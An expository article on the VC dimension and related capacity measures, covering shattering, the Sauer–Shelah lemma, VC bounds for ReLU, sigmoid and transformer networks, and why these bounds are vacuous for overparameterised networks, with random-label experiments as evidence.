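# Fat-shattering dimension and VC dimension as explanations of generalisation in deep networks

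## What does the VC dimension measure, and what does it promise about new data?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a family of yes/no classification rules is. It is the size of the largest set of points on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. The measure belongs to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule that fits past examples will also work on new ones. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), the Soviet mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the theorem that gives the measure its importance. They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in a short note in 1968.

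The reasoning behind the measure is that a good fit is no evidence of a real regularity if the family of rules is so flexible that some member fits any data. When a rule from an inflexible family fits a large sample, the fit is unlikely to be luck.

Deep neural networks are a hard case for this reasoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes how large networks can fit randomly assigned labels, yet networks of the same kind predict well on new data after training on the true labels. The question is how much of that success a measure of richness can explain. The candidates are the VC dimension, which depends only on the sign of a network's output, and the fat-shattering dimension, a later measure that also depends on how far the output is from the decision threshold.

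### Errors, networks and the need for uniform convergence

Suppose a learner receives m examples, each consisting of an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and a label, +1 or −1. The examples are independent draws from a probability distribution the learner does not know, and new examples will come from the same distribution. A function's training error is the fraction of the m examples that it labels wrongly, and its test error is the probability that it labels a new example wrongly. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, so a function with a training error of 0.02 and a test error of 0.07 has a gap of 0.05.

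A feed-forward network consists of units in layers, and signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum z. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z). A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The last unit usually outputs its sum without applying an activation function, so the network computes a real number f(x) from an input x, and the label is +1 if that number is above zero and −1 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, write W for the number of weights, including biases, and L for the number of layers. Training changes the weights but not the arrangement of units. A hypothesis class is the set of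 functions that a learner could output, which here is the set of all functions that one arrangement computes as its weights vary.

The gap between training and test error is easy to bound for a single function chosen before anyone has looked at the data. The function's training error is an average of m independent zero-or-one outcomes whose mean is the test error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the two errors differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). With m = 50,000, they are within about 0.006 of each other with probability at least 95%.

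The premise does not hold in training, because the learner picks its function after seeing the data. An extreme learner could store all 50,000 training examples, repeat the stored label for each and answer +1 everywhere else. Its training error would be zero whatever the labels were, so it would carry no information about the test error.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis addressed this difficulty by requiring a stronger kind of convergence, called uniform convergence. It means that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. When it holds, it covers whichever function the learner chooses, no matter how the learner chooses it.

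If the class contains only N functions, proving uniform convergence takes one more step. The chance that at least one function has misleading training results is at most N times the chance for a single one. Solving for the gap, Zhao obtains √((log(2N) + log(1/δ))/(2m)), where δ is the probability of failure and log is the natural logarithm. This bound grows slowly with N because it depends only on the logarithm of N. For a learner that searches through a million functions with m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.013, roughly double the figure for a single fixed function. But a network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, and the formula gives no guarantee for an infinite class, so the theory needs another way of counting them.

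### Shattering

A class of functions shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2^k ways of assigning +1 or −1 to those points, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

To prove that the VC dimension is at least k, it is enough to find one set of k points that the class shatters. To prove that it is less than k, one has to show that the class shatters no set of k points. For example, a threshold rule on the real line outputs +1 at or above some threshold and −1 below it. The class of these rules shatters any single point but no pair of points, because no threshold rule outputs +1 on the left point and −1 on the right one. Its VC dimension is therefore 1.

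Half-planes are the standard example in two dimensions. Each rule labels points +1 on one side of a straight line and −1 on the other. If three points are the corners of a triangle, a line can separate any one of them from the other two, with either side labelled +1. A line that misses the triangle gives all three the same label, which can also be +1 or −1, so all eight assignments are possible.

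Any four points have a labelling that no half-plane can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on a segment between two of them, no half-plane can give it −1 and the other three +1, because a half-plane that contains those three also contains every point between them. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. No half-plane can give +1 to one pair of opposite corners and −1 to the other pair, because the crossing diagonals would then have to lie on opposite sides of its boundary, which is impossible. So the VC dimension of half-planes is 3.

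The same class in n dimensions, where a flat surface replaces the line, has VC dimension n + 1. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) uses linear algebra to prove that the VC dimension is at most n + 1. Appending a constant 1 to each of n + 2 points gives n + 2 vectors in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Some weighted sum of these vectors, with weights that are not all zero, therefore equals zero, and this relation rules out at least one labelling of the points.

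A linear rule in n dimensions has n weights and one offset, so here the VC dimension is exactly the number of parameters. It is tempting to take this as the general rule, and it is false. Consider the class of functions sign(sin(ax)) on the real line, where a is the only parameter. The construction in *Seminar* (2025), a set of worked solutions for a university course in statistical machine learning, shows that this class shatters the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for as many points as one cares to take. Let bⱼ be 0 if the j-th point should get +1, and 1 if it should get −1, and set

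a = π(1 + b₁·10 + b₂·100 + b₃·1000 + …).

For the labels +1, −1, +1 on the first three points, this gives a = 101π. The products ax are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. The same reasoning works for any labelling of any number of these points. Multiplying a by the i-th point, 10^(−i), turns the later terms of the sum into even multiples of π, which leave the sine unchanged. The i-th term adds π exactly when bᵢ = 1, which flips the sign. The rest of the sum lies between 0 and π, where the sine is positive. This one-parameter class therefore has infinite VC dimension.

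The construction works because a real number has unlimited digits, and it stores one label in each digit of a. A computer that keeps a in 32 bits has at most 2³² values to choose from, so it could shatter no more than 32 points. A class can also have far more parameters than its VC dimension. Replacing the slope of a line with the sum of a million separate numbers adds almost a million parameters but leaves the class with exactly the same functions. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine a class's capacity, although the two are close for many classes.

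### The growth function and the Sauer–Shelah lemma

Two functions that agree on every point of a sample give it the same labelling, which suggests counting labellings instead of functions. The growth function of a class, Γ(m), is the largest number of distinct labellings that the class produces on any m points. It is at most 2^m, and it equals 2^m exactly when the class shatters some set of m points. For thresholds on the line it is m + 1, because the labelling depends only on where the label switches among the m points. For half-planes it is 2, 4, 8 and 14 for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it first falls below 2^m at m = 4.

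The Sauer–Shelah lemma controls what happens after that first shortfall. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972, shortly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis had obtained the same result. If the VC dimension is d, then

Γ(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m ≥ d the right-hand side is at most (em/d)^d. So the growth function doubles with every new point up to m = d and from there on grows no faster than a polynomial. Half-planes, with d = 3, produce at most 166,751 labellings of 100 points, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ conceivable ones.

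Sutherland derives the lemma from a result due to Alain Pajor: on any finite set S, the number of labellings that a class produces is at most the number of subsets of S that it shatters, counting the empty set as one. The proof is by induction on the number of labellings. We take a point x in S on which two functions of the class disagree, and split the class into the functions that label x +1 and those that label it −1. No labelling appears in both halves, so the total number of labellings is the sum of the numbers for each half. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. Adding the numbers of shattered subsets counts a subset T twice if both halves shatter it. However, the full class then also shatters T together with x, which neither half can do alone, and this extra subset makes up for the double count. The lemma follows because a class of VC dimension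 d shatters no subset with more than d points, and the sum in the lemma is the number of subsets of S with at most d points.

### The VC bound

With a finite count in hand, the argument for finite classes almost goes through. One obstacle remains, which is that the test error depends on the whole distribution and not just on m points. The proof that Zhao sketches gets round this by imagining a second sample of m examples, the "ghost sample", and comparing the error on the first sample with the error on the second. Given the 2m examples together, the class has at most Γ(2m) ≤ (2em/d)^d labellings to offer. Since the samples come from the same distribution, swapping an example of one for its partner in the other at random changes nothing in the statistics. For any one labelling, such random swaps produce a large difference between the two errors only with exponentially small probability. Multiplying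 by the number of labellings and solving for the gap gives the VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a generalisation gap of at most a constant times

√((d log(m/d) + log(1/δ))/m).

This guarantee holds for every function in the class, so it applies regardless of how the training procedure searches or where it stops. It also holds for every data distribution, whether or not the inputs are smooth, clustered or otherwise well behaved. It assumes only that the examples are independent and that the new data come from the same source as the old. The bound limits only the gap between training and test error. If a class of low VC dimension contains no function that fits the data, the two errors will be close together but both high.

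The guarantee weakens as d grows. Suppose m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and the constant is 1. For d = 10, the VC dimension of linear rules on nine inputs, the square root is 0.042, so a rule with a training error of 3% would have a test error of at most about 7%. For d = 10,000, a fifth of the number of examples, the square root is 0.57, so even with zero training error the bound is above the 0.5 error expected from random guessing.

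A constant of 1 is generous, too. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a version with all constants explicit, √(2d log(em/d)/m) + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)), and this comes to 0.067 for d = 10 and 1.03 for d = 10,000. The form that *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes to the 1971 paper has larger constants. It concerns averages of ±1 outputs, which differ by twice as much as the corresponding error rates, and after halving it allows a gap of about 0.13 even for d = 10. (The explicit version also has log(em/d) where the shorthand has log(m/d). The difference matters when d is close to m, because there the shorthand shrinks towards zero and is no longer a sensible guide.)

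A bound on an error rate is vacuous when it is at or above the trivial value, which is 1 for any error rate, or 0.5 if the comparison is with coin-tossing. A vacuous bound can be a correct theorem, but it rules nothing out. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls bounds from the VC dimension and several of its successors vacuous for networks of practical size.

The bound is tighter for learners that fit their data perfectly. If some function in the class labels everything correctly and the learner returns a function with zero training error, the square root disappears, and the bound on the test error is of order (d log(m/d) + log(1/δ))/m. With the constant again at 1, that is 0.002 for d = 10 and 0.32 for d = 10,000. This is an improvement, but for the larger class it still allows about one mistake in three.

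Under the same assumptions, no proof can improve on the VC bound except in the constants and the logarithm. According to a theorem in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, for every learning algorithm that outputs functions from a class of VC dimension d, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, its test error exceeds the best in the class by more than √(d/(320m)). This lower bound is small (0.025 for d = 10,000 and m = 50,000), so it leaves a wide range of possible errors in any particular case. But it establishes how the guarantee must depend on d/m, and it implies that no algorithm can learn reliably from a class of infinite VC dimension if the distribution may be anything. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) therefore treats the VC bound as the best available, up to a constant, among bounds that ignore both the data and the training algorithm. Any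 substantial improvement has to use more information about the data, the algorithm or the function that training selects.

### Noise, margins and size

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise on a particular sample. Each input xᵢ in the sample is given a random sign σᵢ = ±1, and the complexity is the largest value of (1/m)Σσᵢf(xᵢ) over all functions f in the class, averaged over the random signs. For functions with outputs ±1, it is 0 if the class has only one member and 1 if the class shatters the sample. Sutherland shows that it is at most √(2 log Γ(m)/m), so the VC dimension bounds it by limiting Γ(m). It can be far smaller than this bound when the class has little freedom on the sample.

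The margin takes the size of the network's output into account. For an example with label y = ±1 and output f(x), the margin is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when the output is also far from the threshold. On an example with label +1, outputs of 0.001 and 10 give the same classification, which is all the VC dimension depends on, but their margins differ by a factor of ten thousand. A large margin means little on its own, because multiplying the last unit's weights and bias by a thousand multiplies every margin by a thousand without changing any predicted label. A theory that uses margins must therefore also limit the size of the weights or of the outputs.

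A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than training examples (W > m). Such networks are common. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* compares well-known image classifiers from the ImageNet competition, and all of them have more parameters than the 1.2 million training images, the largest about a thousand times as many. If a network's VC dimension equalled its number of parameters, as it does for linear rules, the VC bound would be vacuous for all these classifiers. Parameter counts alone cannot establish that the bound is vacuous, however, because the VC dimension depends on what the parameters do, as the sine example shows.

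## How large is the VC dimension of a deep network?

A network built from standard units has a finite VC dimension, which for some architectures is much larger than the number of weights W. The difference depends on the activation function and usually on the number of layers L. The known bounds give only the order of growth, not the constant factors.

The simplest case is a network of threshold units, which output 1 when the weighted sum of their inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. The largest VC dimension of a threshold network with W weights is of order W log W, whatever its depth. Thomas Cover (1968) and Eric Baum and David Haussler (1989) proved the upper bound, and Wolfgang Maass (1994) showed that some networks reach it.

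A ReLU or sigmoid unit outputs a real number, which can carry much more information than the single bit a threshold unit outputs. For activation functions made of polynomial pieces, such as the ReLU, Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved an upper bound of order W² on the VC dimension in 1995. Nobody knew whether any network came near this bound until Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* (full version 1997), constructed networks that reach it. However, their networks become deeper as they gain weights, while many practical networks have few layers. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov therefore included depth in the bounds in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (1998), proving an upper bound of order WL log W + WL² and a lower bound of order WL.

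In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues nearly closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers. The lower bound is of order WL log(W/L) and the upper bound is of order WL log W, so they agree up to a constant unless L is almost as large as W. The upper bound holds for every such network, but the lower bound holds only for networks constructed to reach it, so a particular network may have a much smaller VC dimension. According to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), the VC dimension is typically at least W.

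Sigmoid networks are harder to analyse. Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag first proved in 1993 that their VC dimension is finite. Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, gave the first polynomial bound, of order (WU)², where U is the number of units. Since U can be nearly as large as W, this bound may grow like W⁴, while Koiran and Sontag's networks reach only W². *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) attributes the larger upper bounds for sigmoid-like functions to the limits of current mathematics, so these bounds are weak evidence that sigmoid networks are richer than ReLU networks. The upper and lower bounds still did not match in May 2026, according to *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026). Restricting the inputs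 can make the upper bound much smaller. For two-layer sigmoid networks whose inputs are integers in a limited range, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) lists a bound of order W, from a textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett.

| Activation | Order that some networks reach | Order that no network exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
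| Sigmoid | W² (depth growing with W) | (WU)² |

Bounds of the same order hold for the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions by giving each point its own threshold. A function value f(x) exceeds a threshold t exactly when f(x) − t is positive. A network can compute this difference if its last unit takes t as an extra input, which adds only one weight.

### The upper bound: counting regions of weight space

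The proof fixes m inputs and treats the W weights as variables. Each setting of the weights is a point in W-dimensional space and gives one labelling of the m inputs. If the network shatters the inputs, all 2^m labellings occur somewhere in this space. An upper bound on the number of labellings therefore gives an upper bound on m.

The main tool is a theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, m polynomials of degree at most D in n variables, with n ≤ m, produce at most 2(2emD/n)^n different combinations of signs. The one-variable case shows why there is a limit. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots unless it is zero everywhere, so m such polynomials have at most mD roots in total. These roots cut the line into at most mD + 1 intervals, and no polynomial changes sign inside an interval. Warren's theorem extends this count to many variables.

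The output of a ReLU network is not a polynomial in its weights, because each unit switches between two formulas. With one hidden unit and the input x = 1, for instance, the output w₂·max(0, w₁) equals w₁w₂ where w₁ is positive and 0 elsewhere. But it is a polynomial within any region of weight space where no unit switches on or off for any of the m inputs. The proof counts these regions one layer at a time:

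1. The sum in each first-layer unit is a linear function of the weights. With k₁ units and m inputs there are mk₁ such functions, and their signs determine which units are on for which inputs. By Warren's theorem, they divide the space into at most 2(2emk₁/W₁)^W₁ regions, where W₁ is the number of weights in the first layer.
2. Inside one region, each first-layer unit outputs either 0 or its sum. The sums in the second layer are therefore polynomials of degree 2 in the W₂ weights of the first two layers. Their signs divide the region further, and Warren's theorem limits the number of pieces again.
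3. The same step works for each later layer, with polynomials of degree i at layer i. In the final regions the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most L for each input, and one more use of the theorem counts its sign patterns.

Multiplying these counts gives at most (4emL)^(W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L) labellings, where Wᵢ is the number of weights in layers 1 to i. The exponent is at most LW. Shattering m points requires 2^m labellings, so m is at most LW log₂(4emL). This bound grows only logarithmically in m, so the inequality fails once m exceeds a constant times WL log W.

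The exponent also explains the effect of depth. In a ReLU network, a first-layer weight appears in the polynomials of every later layer, so it counts L times in the exponent, while a last-layer weight counts once. Weights near the input therefore raise the bound most. A threshold unit outputs a constant 0 or 1 inside each region, so the sums in the next layer depend only on that layer's own weights. Every weight then counts once, and the factor L disappears from the bound. If the activation function has quadratic pieces, the polynomials' degree roughly doubles at each layer, and taking the logarithm adds a term of order WL².

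### The lower bound: labels in the digits of a weight

The lower bound comes from a construction called bit extraction, which stores the labels in the binary digits of a few weights, much as the sine example stored them in the decimal digits of *a*. Unlike the sine function, a network has to use its layers to read the digits out.

Each input has two parts. The first selects one of n weights, the second selects one of that weight's M digits, and the network outputs that digit as the label. Some choice of digits produces any given labelling of the nM possible inputs, so the network shatters all of them.

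Take a single weight with four digits, and suppose the four points should have the labels +1, −1, +1, +1. With 1 standing for +1 and 0 for −1, the weight is 0.1011 in binary, which is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875. The method of Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov compares the number with 1/2 to get the first digit, then doubles the number and subtracts that digit to bring the next one to the front:

- 0.6875 is at least 0.5, so the first digit is 1, and 2 × 0.6875 − 1 leaves 0.375.
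- 0.375 is below 0.5, so the second digit is 0, and 2 × 0.375 − 0 leaves 0.75.
- 0.75 is at least 0.5, so the third digit is 1, and 2 × 0.75 − 1 leaves 0.5.
- 0.5 is at least 0.5, so the fourth digit is 1.

The last layers then pick out the digit that the input specifies. The sixteen possible values of the weight produce all sixteen labellings of the four points.

The whole network needs 34 weights to shatter only four points, but all the stored weights share the layers that read the digits. In general, the construction has 2M layers and n + 10M − 7 weights. With n = 1,000 and M = 100, a network of 200 layers and 1,993 weights shatters 100,000 points, about fifty for each weight.

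Bartlett and colleagues obtained the extra logarithmic factor in the lower bound by extracting several binary digits at a time. They also proved that bit extraction cannot do better, because a ReLU network can recover even the last binary digit of every M-digit whole number only if M is at most of order L log(W/L).

All these constructions need very precise weights. In the four-digit example, the first comparison has to distinguish 7/16 from 8/16, so the ReLU units form a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/16, which takes a slope of 16. With M digits the slope is 2^M. The version by Bartlett and colleagues uses slopes of 2^(M+2), or about 5 × 10³⁰ for M = 100, and changing a stored weight by 2^(−100) can change a label. The VC dimension does not account for the size or precision of the weights. A scale-sensitive measure would penalise these constructions, because only enormous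 weights turn differences in the last digits into clearly separated outputs.

Limited precision caps the VC dimension of a deep network, as it did in the sine example. A network with a fixed architecture and W weights of B bits each has at most 2^(WB) weight settings, so its VC dimension is at most WB at any depth. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved a similar bound, of order WB + W log W, that also allows the connections between units to vary. A network therefore needs many bits per weight to shatter many more points than it has weights.

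Vardi and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with about √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can reproduce any labelling of any N points that are not too close together. Such networks can therefore shatter more than a few peculiar sets of points. Each weight needs about √N bits. The distance assumption is essential, since Sontag had shown that fitting completely arbitrary sets of N points takes a number of weights proportional to N. Vardi and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist, but left open whether ordinary training ever finds them.

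### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, which receive a text as a sequence of T tokens (words or fragments of words). Each layer has an attention step, in which every position collects information from other positions according to computed scores, and a feed-forward step, in which a small network processes each position separately. The transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a longer text adds no weights, though it could still add capacity.

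In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied hard attention, where each position collects information only from the position with the highest score (or from several, if they tie). They proved an upper bound on the VC dimension of order LW log(TW) and a lower bound of order LW log(TW/L). The proof of the upper bound extends the region-counting proof. The signs of the differences between scores determine which position has the highest score, and inside a region these differences are polynomials in the weights. With T positions, comparing all pairs for each position that collects information adds about T³ polynomials per input and attention unit. These add very little to the bound, because under Warren's theorem their number appears only inside a logarithm.

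The lower bound comes from using the text as a lookup table. The positions hold every possible string of about log₂ T binary digits, and a number built from the weights gives the address of the string with the desired labels. One lookup supplies about log₂ T labels. Chaining L lookups requires packing L addresses into one number, so this construction also depends on very precise weights.

Yang and colleagues extended the analysis to chains of thought, in which a model generates T′ tokens and only the last one is the answer. If the training data contain the whole chain and some transformer in the class generates every chain correctly, a learner can choose any transformer that reproduces each step, a rule known as teacher forcing. The number of examples it needs is proportional to LW log((T + T′)W), apart from factors that depend on the desired error and confidence. Any other learning rule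 needs at least order LW log((T + T′)W/L) examples in the worst case. A longer chain therefore requires few additional examples, at least when the training data contain all of it.

Their model omits softmax attention, which practical transformers use. Softmax gives each position a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, and Warren's theorem does not cover exponentials. The model also omits layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between layers, and it assumes exact arithmetic.

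*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) bounds the VC dimension of transformers with both softmax and layer normalisation. For an input of length n, the VC dimension is at most of order n⁴, and for some transformers it is at least of order n. The proof builds on the method of Karpinski and Macintyre. Attention computes one exponential for each pair of positions, so the number of exponentials is of order n², and the upper bound grows with the square of that number.

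The gap between n and n⁴ is wide, and the result is for an architecture of fixed size, so it doesn't show how the VC dimension depends on W or L. The lower bound is consistent with the logarithmic growth under hard attention because it comes from a transformer whose position codes (the numbers that mark each token's position) change with the function to be computed, while Yang and colleagues keep these codes fixed.

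Dooley and colleagues leave rounding out of their analysis. They argue that the omission matters little in practice, because developers routinely reduce the precision of trained language models without a catastrophic loss of accuracy. This also suggests that trained models store little information in the low-order digits of their weights, where bit extraction puts it.

A more general result covers almost every architecture but gives no rates. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fixed feed-forward network made of standard layers, including a softmax transformer with a fixed input length, has a finite VC dimension. The layers cannot use functions that oscillate forever, such as the sine in the one-parameter example. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that a finite VC dimension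 is too coarse a property to distinguish between architectures.

### Two networks in numbers

LeNet-300-100 is a small fully connected network from the 1990s for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 pixel inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. A version with ReLU units and a single yes/no output has 265,701 weights in three layers, so WL log₂ W is about 14 million. Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound, with all its constants, is about 12 million, and storing each weight in 32 bits lowers the limit to 8.5 million. Even a VC dimension equal to the number of weights would be more than four times the number of images in MNIST, the standard training set for this task, which has 60,000.

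Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights in 126 layers, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. For this model, WL log₂ W is about 2 × 10¹⁵, or 126 times the number of training tokens. Using log₂(TW) with the model's maximum context of about 131,000 tokens raises the figure to 2.8 × 10¹⁵. These figures only indicate a scale, since the theorems behind them do not cover softmax. The limit from precision does apply, because it depends only on the number of possible settings of the weights. Meta released the weights in a 16-bit format, so for any yes/no question about a text, the VC dimension is at most 16 × 405 billion, or about 6.5 trillion.

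The VC bound requires independent examples, and tokens are not independent, because each one depends on those before it. The word "pawn", for example, is likely to appear in a text that already contains "rook" and "bishop". In the theorems of Yang and colleagues, one example is a whole sequence. Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the training, and 15.6 trillion tokens make about 1.9 billion sequences of that length. The limit of 6.5 trillion is less than half the number of tokens, but about 3,400 times the number of sequences. Even 1.9 billion may overstate the number of independent examples, since several sequences can come from one long document and many documents on the web repeat each other.

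## Why do VC bounds say nothing useful about networks with more weights than training examples?

A VC bound is vacuous when the class can shatter a set as large as the training sample, because the VC dimension d is then at least the number of training examples m. This holds even for the tighter bound that applies to learners that fit their training data perfectly. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) states that, for these learners, the test error is at most (2/m)(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. When d = m, the first term alone is about 4.9. The bound falls below 1 only when d is less than about a twelfth of m.

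Having more weights than training examples does not by itself make VC bounds useless for a class of networks. But Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how easily this happens in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using a theorem about a simple network and experiments on standard image classifiers.

### A small network that fits any labels

According to the theorem, for any m distinct points in n dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can produce any outputs on those points, and therefore any labels. The network first uses n weights to project the points onto a line, in a direction that keeps them distinct. In order, the projected points are x₁ < x₂ < … < x_m. The network has m hidden units, and unit j outputs max(0, x − bⱼ), where bⱼ lies below xⱼ and above the point before it. Unit j therefore outputs zero at all earlier points and a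 positive number from xⱼ onwards.

This makes the output weights easy to find one at a time. Only the first unit is on at x₁, so its output weight alone determines the value there. The second unit comes on at x₂, and its output weight can correct for the first unit's contribution. Each later unit corrects the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier points. For points at 1, 2 and 3 with labels +1, −1 and +1, and biases at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the output weights are 2, −8 and 16. The output at the third point is then 2 × 2.5 − 8 × 1.5 + 16 × 0.5 = 1. If the points were ten times closer together, the output weights would have to be ten times larger, but the VC dimension doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

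The theorem does not cover every network with 2m + n weights. Its construction needs so few because all hidden units share one projection. In an ordinary fully connected network, each hidden unit has its own n input weights, so the same construction for 50,000 small colour images (n = 2,352) would need about 118 million weights instead of 102,352. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (2023) cites Sontag's lower bound of (m − 1)/2 weights for arbitrary points in general position, which leaves little room for a design with fewer weights than the shared-projection one.

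### True labels and random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested networks that people used in practice. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cats and lorries, and made a copy in which every image had a random label. They trained the same networks with the same settings on both versions, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The runs below used neither weight decay, which keeps weights small, nor data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. All four networks fitted the true labels perfectly.

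| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

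A network trained on random labels can't exceed 10% accuracy on new images except by luck. Surprisingly, training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. With weight decay switched on, Inception still fitted the random labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, because the networks learned the remaining regularity while memorising the noise.

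The result nearly carried over to ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, again without regularisation, it reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy.

A VC-type bound depends only on the class and on m, so it has the same value for both of Inception's CIFAR-10 runs. It must also hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels, where Inception's generalisation gap was about 0.90. Unless that sample was very unusual, every correct VC-type bound for this network at m = 50,000 is therefore at least about 0.90, although the gap with true labels was 0.14.

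In the table, Inception and the network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of weights and both fit the true labels perfectly, but Inception's test accuracy is 33 percentage points higher. The upper bounds on VC dimension grow with depth, so they are larger for Inception, the deeper network, even though it generalises better.

### What one fitted labelling proves

Zhang and colleagues conclude that several successful architectures can "shatter the training data". Their experiments do not quite establish this, because shattering m examples requires fitting all 2^m labellings, and each run tests only one.

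A single random labelling is still strong evidence, because the experimenters did not choose it to be easy. Suppose we group the ten classes into two sets of five, so that each image has a random yes/no label. If the network could fit fewer than 5% of all such labellings, it would fail on a random one at least 95% of the time. One success therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that the network can fit at least 5% of them. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class that produces 5% of the 2^m labellings of m = 50,000 points has a VC dimension of at least about 24,800. This is about half of what shattering would show, but it still makes the bound vacuous, because the formula for perfect fits gives an error bound of 3.4 and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

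Rademacher complexity is the average best fit to random labels, and the best fit to a single random labelling is usually close to that average. This follows from a standard concentration inequality, because changing one of the m labels changes the best fit by at most 2/m. With m = 50,000, one perfect fit puts the Rademacher complexity above 0.98 with 95% confidence.

Rademacher complexity, unlike the VC dimension, depends on the actual inputs, but it ignores their true labels, so it has the same value in both of Zhang and colleagues' runs. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting bound: the test error is at most the training error plus the Rademacher complexity plus 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)). With a complexity near 1, this bound allows any test error. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same objection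 applies to the fat-shattering dimension unless the network is restricted further, and that Peter Bartlett's 1998 bound based on weight size does not apply to ReLU networks.

Becker and colleagues also looked for the capacity to fit random labels in networks trained on true labels. They attached an extra output layer to an image transformer and trained only that layer to predict a random label for each ImageNet image. The layer predicted about 70% of the labels correctly, so the features learned from true labels still identified many individual images. When they penalised the network for making such predictions possible, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points, but a different network got worse on the smaller CIFAR-100 set. The method measures one trained network and not the best fit over a whole class, so it is only a stand-in for Rademacher complexity. Even so, the CIFAR-100 result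 is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks generalise well because they cannot memorise.

### Tight for the worst data, loose for real data

The VC bound can be loose for a particular data distribution, but it is nearly exact for the worst one, as the lower bound of √(d/(320m)) implies. When some function in the class labels the data perfectly, the lowest worst-case error that any learning algorithm can guarantee is of order min(d/m, 1) (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020, *A Theory of Universal Learning*).

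The proof of the lower bound uses a distribution that can be built on any shattered set. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives one point probability 1 − 4ε and divides the remaining 4ε equally among d other points. Since the class contains every labelling of these points, a learner cannot infer the labels of unseen points from those it has seen, and it guesses half of them wrong on average. To bring its error down to ε, it must see at least half of the d rare points. Only a fraction 4ε of the examples fall on rare points, so it needs about d/(8ε) examples or more.

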